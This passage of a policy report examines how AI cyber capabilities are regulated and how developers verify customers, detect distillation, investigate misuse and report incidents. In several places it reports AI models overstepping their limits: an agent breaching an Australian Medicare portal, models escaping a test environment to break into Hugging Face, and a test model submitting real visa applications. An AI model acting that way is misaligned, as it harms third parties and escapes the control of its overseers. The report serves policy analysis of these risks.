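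The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any listed technology, even if the export has already begun. They must state the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The requirement covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and any change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control.

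China had recently dealt with such a change of control. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. As 荣 explains, the case helped push China toward formal controls. With the catalogue, a company like Manus would know in advance which technology it could not freely take with it.

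### One small hacking model under each test

Suppose a twelve-person American company called Tern downloads a free model with 8 billion parameters. Tern trains the model further on published exploits and rewards it each time an attack on a test server works. The resulting model is mediocre at most things but very good at breaking into one common kind of server. Tern sells it to security firms.

A standard way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, training the free model took about 7 × 10²³ operations. Tern's extra training might add a hundredth of that. The total is less than 1% of 10²⁶.

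**Training compute.** Tern's model is far below the compute thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and China's draft, and the interim threshold for the 2024 cloud rule. Which compute a law counts can matter as much as where it sets the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training along with later changes, so if Tern had started from a model above 10²⁶ operations, its version would have remained a frontier model however little compute Tern added. But the bill's definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a model whose outputs someone else then uses for training, so a small model that acquired its hacking skills by distillation from a very large one would probably still fall outside the definition.

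Revenue and spending thresholds exist to spare small firms from rules written for large ones. That makes sense when dangerous models are expensive to build, but a small firm can cheaply build a model with dangerous hacking abilities. A company with twelve staff will not have spent $1 billion on AI, so a threshold set at that level would not cover it.

**What the model is for.** Tern's product is a tool for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, so it would fit the description in China's draft, regardless of size, if a Chinese company were exporting it. Bug-finding tools for defenders fit the description equally well, and the first controls on intrusion software had the same problem. But China's draft is limited to transfers abroad, so researchers could keep using such tools within China.

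**Measured cyber ability.** Testing what a model can do is the only criterion here that addresses the danger directly, and evaluations of GLM-5.3 show that it can work on a finished model. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to EconoTimes, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber ability of the open-weight models the center evaluated and was about four months behind the best American models. When Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on the ExploitBench test, the model completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

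Anthropic's model scored 13.7% and Z.ai's scored 12.2%, a difference of six attempts, so a legal threshold of 13% would have covered only Anthropic's. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. A regulator would need a margin around the threshold, repeated tests, or both.

A test can also miss a model's cyber abilities if it is run too early. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities grew faster than the company expected during post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model that already works. Tern's model gained nearly all its hacking ability at that stage, so a test of the model Tern had downloaded would have found very little. A broad test of the finished model could also underrate it if only a few of the tasks involved the kind of server it was good at attacking. The tester would also need to know that Tern exists.

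The US executive order of June 2026 uses a **classified threshold**. Such a threshold could draw on intelligence about what attackers lack, and developers could not easily design a model to fall just below it. It could in principle cover Tern, but Tern would not know whether it was covered unless an official told it. Outsiders also could not check whether the government applied the same threshold to every company. Secrecy is more workable for a few large developers that deal with the government regularly.

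| Test for coverage | Would it cover Tern's model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Misses small specialised models, and more of them as training methods improve |
| Revenue and spending | No | Misses small firms and state-funded laboratories with few sales |
| What the model is for | Yes, if the rule applies to domestic sales | Covers many tools that defenders need |
| Measured cyber ability | Yes, if someone tests the finished model | Expensive, imprecise near the line, and useless for models nobody has found |
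| Classified threshold | Possibly | Companies can't tell whether it applies to them |

A regulator could combine these criteria by using compute to decide which developers must pay for cyber tests, and the test results to decide which models carry further duties. Compute suits the first decision because any developer that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations can afford the tests. This approach would have worked better than the 2024 draft, which expected cloud companies to report on hacking abilities they had no way to observe.

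Small models need a less burdensome rule. The government could require anyone who sells a model for finding or exploiting flaws to submit a name, an owner and a description of the product, and could then test some of these models. Tern would probably comply, because it advertises to security firms and wants them to trust it. A front company that built the same model for an intelligence service would have no reason to advertise, and the regulator would probably not hear of it until someone traced an attack to the model.

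## Verifying who a customer is and what they want the model for

A developer that checks its own customers needs to know whether the applicant is a real person, who owns the organisation they work for, and what they want the model for. Months later, it also needs to know whether the same person is still using the account. One document rarely answers more than one of these questions. A person with a genuine passport may work for a company set up by an intelligence service, and an honest security firm may have an employee who lets someone else use their login.

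OpenAI reorganised its checks in August 2026, and Anthropic did so in October. Both companies now ask for much more than an email address and a payment card, but only from people who want model capabilities that ordinary accounts don't include.

### Applying to OpenAI

Suppose Maya Lund tests hospital networks for a living and ChatGPT keeps refusing to help her. She can apply to Daybreak, the OpenAI program first called Trusted Access for Cyber. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the program now has two tiers. OpenAI calls them Blue and Red, and Lund can apply only for Blue because Red is for organisations.

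An individual applicant must secure her account before OpenAI will check her identity. She needs a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables password login and tightens account recovery, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. She also needs a hardware security key, a small device that stores a login credential nobody can copy off it. OpenAI does not accept credentials saved on a phone or in a password manager, and it uses signed information from the key to check which model of key she has. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

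Lund then shows a government ID to Persona, a company that verifies identities for other businesses. OpenAI also runs know-your-customer checks and looks at signals such as the health of her device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. She may also have to describe her security work. OpenAI weighs her identity, the risk, her intended use and her "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours people with a public record of finding flaws.

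Users whom OpenAI approves can turn on Daybreak when they need it, which makes GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse fewer of their requests. The newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users.

Lund's employer can apply for Red through an administrator. It may have to describe its security capabilities, the defensive work it wants help with and the account it will use. Red reduces refusals on the newest general models and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work. The most restricted model, whose launch OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, needs a further approval. Software can reach it only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key would not work from anywhere else.

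OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels affected responses in an earlier version of the program. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary model declined and offered safer help, while the same model with trusted access wrote the exploit. When OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live site, the model with trusted access declined, but the most permissive model built the attack and ran it successfully on a practice server.

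Nearly all of the extra ability to carry out advanced attacks comes with Red. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Its Most Permissive Cybersecurity Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports an OpenAI test of requests such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95%. An impostor who fooled Persona and got into Blue would therefore have gained very little help with advanced attacks, but might still have got exploits for published flaws, which are useful against organisations that are slow to patch.

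OpenAI has found at least one technical fault in its identity verification process. It removed Blue access from the affected individuals and told them to reapply. Its notice does not give the number of accounts or describe the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone received access who should not have.

### Applying to Anthropic

Anthropic began with a small group of selected partners. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. A developer can easily establish that a national power company exists, who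 owns it and why it wants to find flaws in its own systems. Making sure that the company's staff protect their access is harder, and Anthropic set security requirements for that.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It later offered two versions with different levels of access. Claude Fable 5 was broadly available but blocked dual-use cyber work. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, and Anthropic worked with the US government to add more organisations that protect critical infrastructure, as SecurityWeek reported.

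Since October, people outside Glasswing have been able to apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. Lund can apply on her own for the lowest, Defense Access. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she needs a physical government photo ID, and a phone with a camera in case Persona, which Anthropic also uses, asks for a live selfie. She describes her security work and accepts the terms, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Defense Access covers malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real, but developing new exploits requires a higher tier.

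This is a big change from April, when individuals could not apply for Mythos. The Mythos models' clean record in Anthropic's September report predates the change, so it covers only use by selected organisations and does not yet include unknown applicants who apply through a form.

Lund's employer would apply for Red Team Access, which covers penetration testing and exploit development. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither needs all of the following:

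- a business registration at least one year old;
- public information about its testing services;
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security;
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check against an independent source, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The applying firm must also attest that it runs background checks, uses its own devices and has phishing-resistant logins. The firm can give access to at most 75 people, all from the team named in the application.

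These are the most detailed requirements any of the developers has published for testing a customer's purpose. The group that ran its 2025 operation through Claude Code told the model it worked for legitimate security firms, and that claim would not be enough here without certificates and a client. But a patient intelligence service could register a company, wait a year, hire certified testers and do honest work for a few customers, and every document in its application would then be true.

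Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant. The government may know things about a front company that no accreditation body does, so this is probably the hardest of the three tiers for a foreign intelligence service to enter. Existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for the models they already use.

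Anthropic also checks some people who have not applied for anything. According to Techzine, the privacy policy that lets it ask for identification has applied since July to Free, Pro and Max accounts, but not to Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic verifies businesses through a separate procedure in certain cases. A hacker with an ordinary account may therefore never face an identity check. The Cyber Verification Program covers only the abilities that Anthropic withholds from everyone else, and most of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved models weaker than Mythos and Fable.

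### Google's program and a comparison

Google gives selected organisations a cyber model through its Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the first version, which combined Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organisation applies through its Google Cloud contact, and Google runs a background check on its security history and "record of ethical operations". Google has published much less than Anthropic about what applicants need to pass. The table is based on the companies' published descriptions, and their reviewers may ask for more.

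| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals for Blue, organisations for both tiers | Individuals for Defense, organisations for all three tiers | Organisations |
| Is the person real? | Government ID and know-your-customer checks for individuals; a separate process for organisations | Government ID and possibly a selfie, including from whoever applies for an organisation | Left mostly to the organisation, which must give each user a separate login |
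| Who owns the organisation? | No published question about owners | Name, address and registration number; a general ban on majority ownership from places such as China | Background check, with no published ownership rule |
| What is the purpose? | Description of the defensive work | Description of the work, plus evidence of real testing for Red Team | Defensive or academic research only |
| Is it still the same person? | Hardware key for individuals, phishing-resistant login for organisations | Multi-factor login, with stricter rules and user limits in the higher tiers | Phishing-resistant login, and the organisation must track employees' use |
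| What approval unlocks | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: fewer on the newest ones, plus cyber models | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with safeguards that depend on the tier | A Gemini cyber model with CodeMender |
| Use for outside customers | Not under ordinary approval | Separate approval for each service | No sharing or resale of access |

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona to verify individuals. A forged document that gets past Persona for one company would probably get past it for the other. But Persona could also notice the same person using different names at the two companies, which neither company could detect alone. Anthropic's contracts limit its verification partners to verification and fraud prevention, and it is unclear whether that permits such a comparison.

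A developer learns more about a customer's general purpose than about any particular target. Anthropic asks some Red Team applicants, including companies' own testing teams, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future work. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which should keep an honest tester's agent out of neighbouring networks. It offers less protection against a dishonest tester, who can include the victim's systems in the scope.

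Secure logins help establish who is using an account later on. A thief who learns Lund's password can't log in without her security key. The rules on API keys could matter even more. Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop accepting any API keys for that tier on 15 December 2026. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's API key for about three weeks, and with a seven-day limit they would have had to steal at least two more. But the rules cover only members of the program, and many stolen keys will belong to companies that never joined.

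These measures don't stop a customer who wants to share access. Lund could verify herself honestly and then mail her hardware key to someone else, who would log in as her. OpenAI makes people repeat the identity check if they let their account security lapse, but her accomplice would have no reason to let it lapse. Requiring an occasional live selfie would catch him unless Lund kept taking the selfies for him.

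### The Chinese-owned companies that bought access in Singapore

In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI and Google both confirmed the sales, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

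The sales were lawful. The 1260H list restricts what the US Defense Department may buy, but it does not stop American companies from selling to the firms on it. Alibaba is on the list and is asking a court to remove its name. The affiliates rule in export control is suspended, and it extends the Entity List, not the 1260H list. A subsidiary registered in Singapore could therefore sign a contract that its parent in Hangzhou could not.

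The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat Chinese-owned customers differently. OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards. It told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." Google offers its tools in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. Anthropic refuses Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own.

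The customer was a Singapore arm of Alibaba, so its ownership was hardly hidden. OpenAI has a stated policy of serving some Chinese-owned companies, so if it had asked who owned the customer, it would have received a true answer and most likely made the same sale. An ownership check stops a customer only if the developer's policy or the law prohibits sales to its owner.

In September 2025, Anthropic banned firms whose majority owners are in places where Claude is unavailable, such as China, counting indirect stakes. The ban also covers any other organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of such a place. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* adds that the ban reaches beyond Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic's reason is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services,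 wherever their subsidiaries operate. That is a reason for caution but not evidence of hacking, and the reporting on the Singapore sales was about access rather than hacking.

The percentage test would exclude an ordinary subsidiary, but Anthropic's announcement does not specify how to treat a chain of companies. Stakes could be multiplied along the chain, as banks do, or the test could be applied afresh at each level, as under the affiliates rule. If a Shenzhen company owned 80% of a holding company that owned 60% of a Singapore software firm, multiplying would give the Shenzhen company a 48% stake, and the software firm would pass. It would fail if the test were applied at each level. Anthropic could refuse the firm either way under the broader wording about control.

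A Singapore company wholly owned by one private Chinese citizen would also fall outside the percentage test, because the test counts stakes held by companies. Applicants for verification give a name, an address and a registration number, so Anthropic presumably has to identify the owners itself. That might take minutes in a country with a good public register, but it might be impossible elsewhere.

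OpenAI's approach at least lets the company know who its customers are. In June 2026 it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it reported the activity to the US government. The public learned of the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted OpenAI.

### Almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts

If Anthropic's account is right, its ban did not keep Alibaba out. On 10 June 2026, the company wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic's letter accused people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of distilling Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, which produced more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately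 respond to a request for comment.

As in the earlier campaigns against Claude, a single account might not have stood out, since each averaged 26 exchanges a day. Together the accounts had about 640,000 exchanges a day, so the operation would have been obvious if they had all been registered to the same owner. Checks that look at one account at a time are badly suited to detecting an operation spread across many accounts.

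Anthropic had seen the method before, in the campaigns it described in February. The laboratories in those campaigns used unauthorised resellers, which spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. The Alibaba campaign began two months later and was larger than any of the three earlier ones. Its operators may have got past the tighter checks or signed up in other ways.

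Nothing in the published accusation suggests that these accounts had passed the Cyber Verification Program's checks, so the case is evidence about ordinary sign-up, where applicants usually show no identity document.

Identity checks at sign-up would have made this distillation campaign much more expensive. If each borrowed identity that passed the check cost $100, opening 25,000 accounts would cost $2.5 million and involve thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. A hacking group that needs five accounts would pay $500. The $100 figure is invented, but the distillation campaign would cost 5,000 times as much at any price per identity, so a check that stops such a campaign may barely hinder a state's hackers.

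### Asking resellers and business customers who owns them

The Atlantic Council responded to the Singapore sales and the distillation campaigns by proposing that every reseller and business customer in the AI sales chain be required to disclose its beneficial owners. The think tank suggests expanding the affiliates rule as a start.

In practice, a reseller might tell the developer who owns it, collect the same information from each business that buys through it, and pass on the answers or at least check them against the developer's rules. Someone would have to decide how large an ownership stake must be disclosed, who verifies the answers and what happens to a customer that won't reply. The Atlantic Council leaves these details open, and the experience of banks suggests they determine whether such a rule has any effect.

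For the reason already given, disclosure alone would have changed little for the Singapore subsidiaries. Disclosure combined with a ban like Anthropic's would have ended sales to them. Alibaba could then have bought through a company in which it held a minority stake, or through an independent reseller. The proposal is strongest against the use of a reseller, because an honest reseller that had to name its customers' owners would have found Alibaba behind the order. Tracking individuals, which the Atlantic Council also recommends, would help if the same executives appeared at the next company under their own names.

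A disclosure rule would have been less effective against the fraudulent accounts, because the networks that run them are not authorised resellers and would ignore it, just as they ignore the developers' terms. The rule might still have exposed a reseller that presented itself as a normal business, such as the front company that Anthropic says MiniMax set up. That company would have had to name MiniMax, or name someone else and so leave a false statement for investigators to find. Monitoring that links accounts with similar behaviour would probably have done more against the other fraudulent accounts.

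Ownership disclosure would still miss private contractors like the Chinese firm in OpenAI's June report. Anthropic may also refuse an applicant because of who the work is ultimately for. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. But a contractor can leave its government clients off the form, and the developer would need another source, perhaps a government, to discover the omission.

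## Investigating suspicious use and reporting it

A customer who lies on an application still has to tell the model what to do. Developers can usually read those requests, so an investigation can catch customers who got through the earlier checks.

Suppose a web-design firm in Lisbon has used a model for two years to write page layouts. One night, someone uses its API key to send 4,000 requests about a foreign ministry's email servers, and a safety classifier flags some of them. The firm may have started a security business, or it may have been a front all along. An employee could be working for someone else on the side, or a hacker could have stolen the key. The developer has to find out which explanation is right, probably while the requests keep coming.

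### Signals and triage

Besides classifiers, a developer can get alerts from a sudden change in an account's behaviour, a match with a server address published by a security firm, or an outside tip. Developers can also use past cases to find new ones. After Anthropic removed the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, it built automated detectors based on the operators' habits.

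An analyst then triages each alert, taking a few minutes to decide whether it needs hours of investigation. Commands running against a live system are the most urgent, especially if data is leaving the system. A general question about how an attack works can usually wait.

The analyst would also look for signs that the ministry had hired the Lisbon firm. A record of honest security work would help the firm's case but wouldn't be conclusive. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws, and one extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies it had broken into.

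### Why most alerts are false

State-linked hackers are rare among a developer's customers, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest people. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 100 of them state-linked, and its detector catches 90% of the state-linked accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The developer then runs the detector on a separate group of 10,000 accounts that it has verified for access to stronger cyber abilities, 10 of them state-linked.

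| | All accounts | Verified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10 million | 10,000 |
| State-linked accounts | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 47% |
| Analyst hours per true alert, at two hours an alert | 224 | 4 |

The detector is equally accurate in both groups. The results differ because one account in 1,000 is state-linked in the verified group, compared with one in 100,000 in the larger group. If the developer automatically closed every flagged account in the larger group, it would cut off about 110 honest customers for each state-linked one.

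Investigators therefore make the best use of their time by reviewing verified accounts, which also have access to the most dangerous abilities. But the larger group contains ten times as many state-linked accounts, so the developer can't ignore it. The developer could run a simple second test on alerts from this group before a person reviews them, such as checking them against servers that known hackers use. If that test kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones, analysts would receive 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones.

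This works only if the two tests misclassify different people. A penetration tester might fail both because the job is to attack systems.

The same problem makes the figures for verified accounts too optimistic. Most of those accounts belong to security professionals, so the detector would probably flag far more than 0.1% of them. If it flagged 5%, it would produce about 500 false alerts for the same 9 true ones, and fewer than 2% of alerts would be true. Verification would still help if the developer used the information in the application, because an analyst who already knows a tester's client and the dates of the test can clear an alert in minutes.

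### Linking accounts

Once an alert looks serious, analysts search for other accounts run by the same people. They compare payment cards, phone numbers, devices, network addresses, working hours and the wording of requests. One link can save a lot of work by showing that 50 alerts belong to a single case.

In a propaganda case described in Anthropic's report, about 70 news websites appeared to be independent, but their domains had all been registered from France within ten weeks, and the sites shared the same hosting. Investigators connected them to one Claude account and traced the operation to a French advertising agency. AI agents may also leave traces in the files they save. The Changsha hackers' agents saved target lists and standing instructions between sessions, and a distinctive file of that kind could identify the group if it appeared under a new account.

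Unrelated accounts can also share details, since everyone at a university may use the same network address. Hackers can also hide the links between their accounts. The Russian-speaking criminal who tried to reach a pre-release Claude model also opened large numbers of accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal sent traffic through home internet connections and used browsers altered to look like different devices.

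The name on an account may belong to a victim. The French-speaking activist who ran a campaign on stolen keys built a tool that rotated among them, so the malicious requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The Russian-speaking criminal set up fake verification pages that passed a victim's answers to the real service. The victim completed a genuine identity check, and the criminal kept the verified session and copies of the documents. If the Lisbon firm's requests for page layouts continued each morning while the ministry requests arrived at night, theft would be a likely explanation.

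### Judging whether a state is behind it

Analysts attribute an operation by combining several kinds of evidence:

- servers or malware that a known group has used before;
- targets that suit a particular government and would be hard to make money from;
- language, working hours and online nicknames;
- mistakes, such as leaving a private server exposed;
- confirmation from someone with separate evidence.

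Anthropic's attribution of GTG-20006 to Russia uses several clues. One operator was a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz", and the group's methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. Each clue is weak alone, because many criminals speak Russian and a thief could steal a drone maker's secrets to sell them. The combination is much stronger evidence, provided the clues are independent. If Anthropic cites public reports about Midnight Blizzard and another company then cites Anthropic, the second company has added no evidence.

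Developers sometimes see evidence that security firms rarely get, because customers also use models for office work. The propagandists in the Central African Republic had Claude write job descriptions, a system for scoring staff, and employment contracts requiring loyalty to "Russia and its contingent". Contracts like these are better evidence of who an operation works for than the language its members speak. Outside investigators separately confirmed who the people were.

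Intelligence agencies have formal ways to state how sure they are, but AI companies have no common scale. American intelligence analysts separate the likelihood of a conclusion from their confidence in the evidence behind it. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, while "low confidence" means that the sources are thin or doubtful. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run the operation through Claude Code. It says only that its attribution of GTG-20006 is "consistent with" public reporting, which could mean anything from near certainty to an absence of contradictions.

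Anthropic was clearer about what it did and didn't know in the case of the French advertising agency. It said the work might reflect the interests of customers with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, but that it could not confirm who had paid and had found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

A developer doesn't need to know which government is involved before acting, because the requests from Lisbon would break its rules no matter who sent them. Attribution matters more to governments, which may want to impose sanctions or warn other likely targets, so it can usually wait until the intrusion has stopped.

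### Closing accounts and warning victims

Closing an account stops the model from helping the hackers, but it also alerts them. They may open new accounts or switch to another company's model before analysts have found the rest of the operation. Waiting gives analysts more evidence but lets the theft continue. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Because attacks can move that fast, a developer should probably close accounts as it finds them, unless the police have a good reason to ask it to wait. If someone has stolen a customer's key, the developer should cancel the key and contact the customer rather than ban them.

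A developer's logs often contain the names of the targets, so the developer may know about a break-in before the victim does. But it can be difficult to reach everyone affected. Anthropic caught one group that had broken into a software provider and taken data from about 200 of its customers. A warning to the provider would have helped those customers only if the provider passed it on.

Companies have no settled practice for giving such warnings. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its internal investigation first. That case didn't involve a customer misusing the model, but a developer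 investigating a hacker would also be tempted to wait until it was sure.

### What developers have to report

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed laws, and Congress is considering bills. Nearly all of these rules are about models that malfunction or escape control, and they mostly don't cover customers who use a working model to hack someone.

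California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Only one of them, harm from a catastrophic risk, is likely to cover a customer's hacking. The other three are theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. To count as harm from a catastrophic risk, a customer's hacking would have to pass the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. If a person directed the attack, the developer would generally not have to report it, however much damage it did.

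**New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, but does not count a fall in a company's share price toward the $1 billion, which excludes one of the larger costs of a hack. Developers will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at imminent risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a developer that calls the police in New York must still file its report with the state. Illinois has passed a similar law. According to Fischer and Presta, the laws best fit cases in which AI agents break out and hack, but none of the known cases has clearly met the states' definition.

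The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Because indirect harm is included, a customer's misuse could count. If a hacker used a model to shut down a power grid for weeks, the developer would probably have to report it. It would be much harder to classify the theft of emails as a serious incident if the hacker disrupted nothing.

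The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets firmer deadlines. A first report is due within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code mentions cyber attacks as an example of a breach, so it comes closer than the American state laws to covering a customer who uses a model for hacking.

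The AI Office is now testing how far the European duty to report incidents extends. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the incident but that the duty may not cover future ones. Fischer and Presta think it is unclear whether the duty covers even this one, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

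Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). The bill would give developers seven days to report certain problems to the Commerce Department, including a model evading human control, theft of its weights, and a dangerous ability to help with cyber attacks or weapons (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Developers would also have to report near misses if luck, rather than their safeguards, prevented the harm.

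Misuse by a customer isn't on the list, but it could be reported indirectly. If a developer learned from an investigation that its model could run intrusions at a dangerous scale, it would have to report that ability and include "any known or suspected threat actor". The first group whose misuse revealed the ability would therefore appear in a report. Later groups might not, since the developer would have learned nothing new about the model from them. The Commerce Department could close this gap, because the bill lets it add categories by regulation.

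The bill would cover only models that the department designates as a significant risk. That could also leave gaps, because many of the hackers in Anthropic's September report used models weaker than the company's best. Moran told Reuters that the bill is more targeted than a House proposal and may become law sooner, PYMNTS reports. Three of the four triggers for the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report require no actual harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

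**The White House.** In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. The White House's AI task force responded by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The phrase "incidents involving their models" could include a customer using a model to hack, but the events that prompted the demand were all actions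 that models took without being asked.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for a first report | Does a customer's hacking count? | Who receives reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Only an attack with no meaningful human oversight and catastrophic harm | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
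| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Possibly, if serious harm follows | EU AI Office |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or continuing danger | Not in itself, but a report must name any suspected group | Commerce Department |
| White House demand | Announced in October 2026 | Immediately | Unclear | Process still in design |

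Suppose the developer finds that a foreign intelligence service stole the Lisbon firm's key and used it to copy 200,000 emails from the ministry. The developer would not have to tell California or New York. It might have to tell the AI Office, depending on how lawyers read "indirectly". Under Moran's bill, whether it had to report the case would depend on whether the case revealed an ability that it had not already reported. Reporting duties would be similar for most of the state-linked operations that companies have published, so the public knows about those operations mainly because the companies chose to disclose them.

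### Publishing a case or reporting it in confidence

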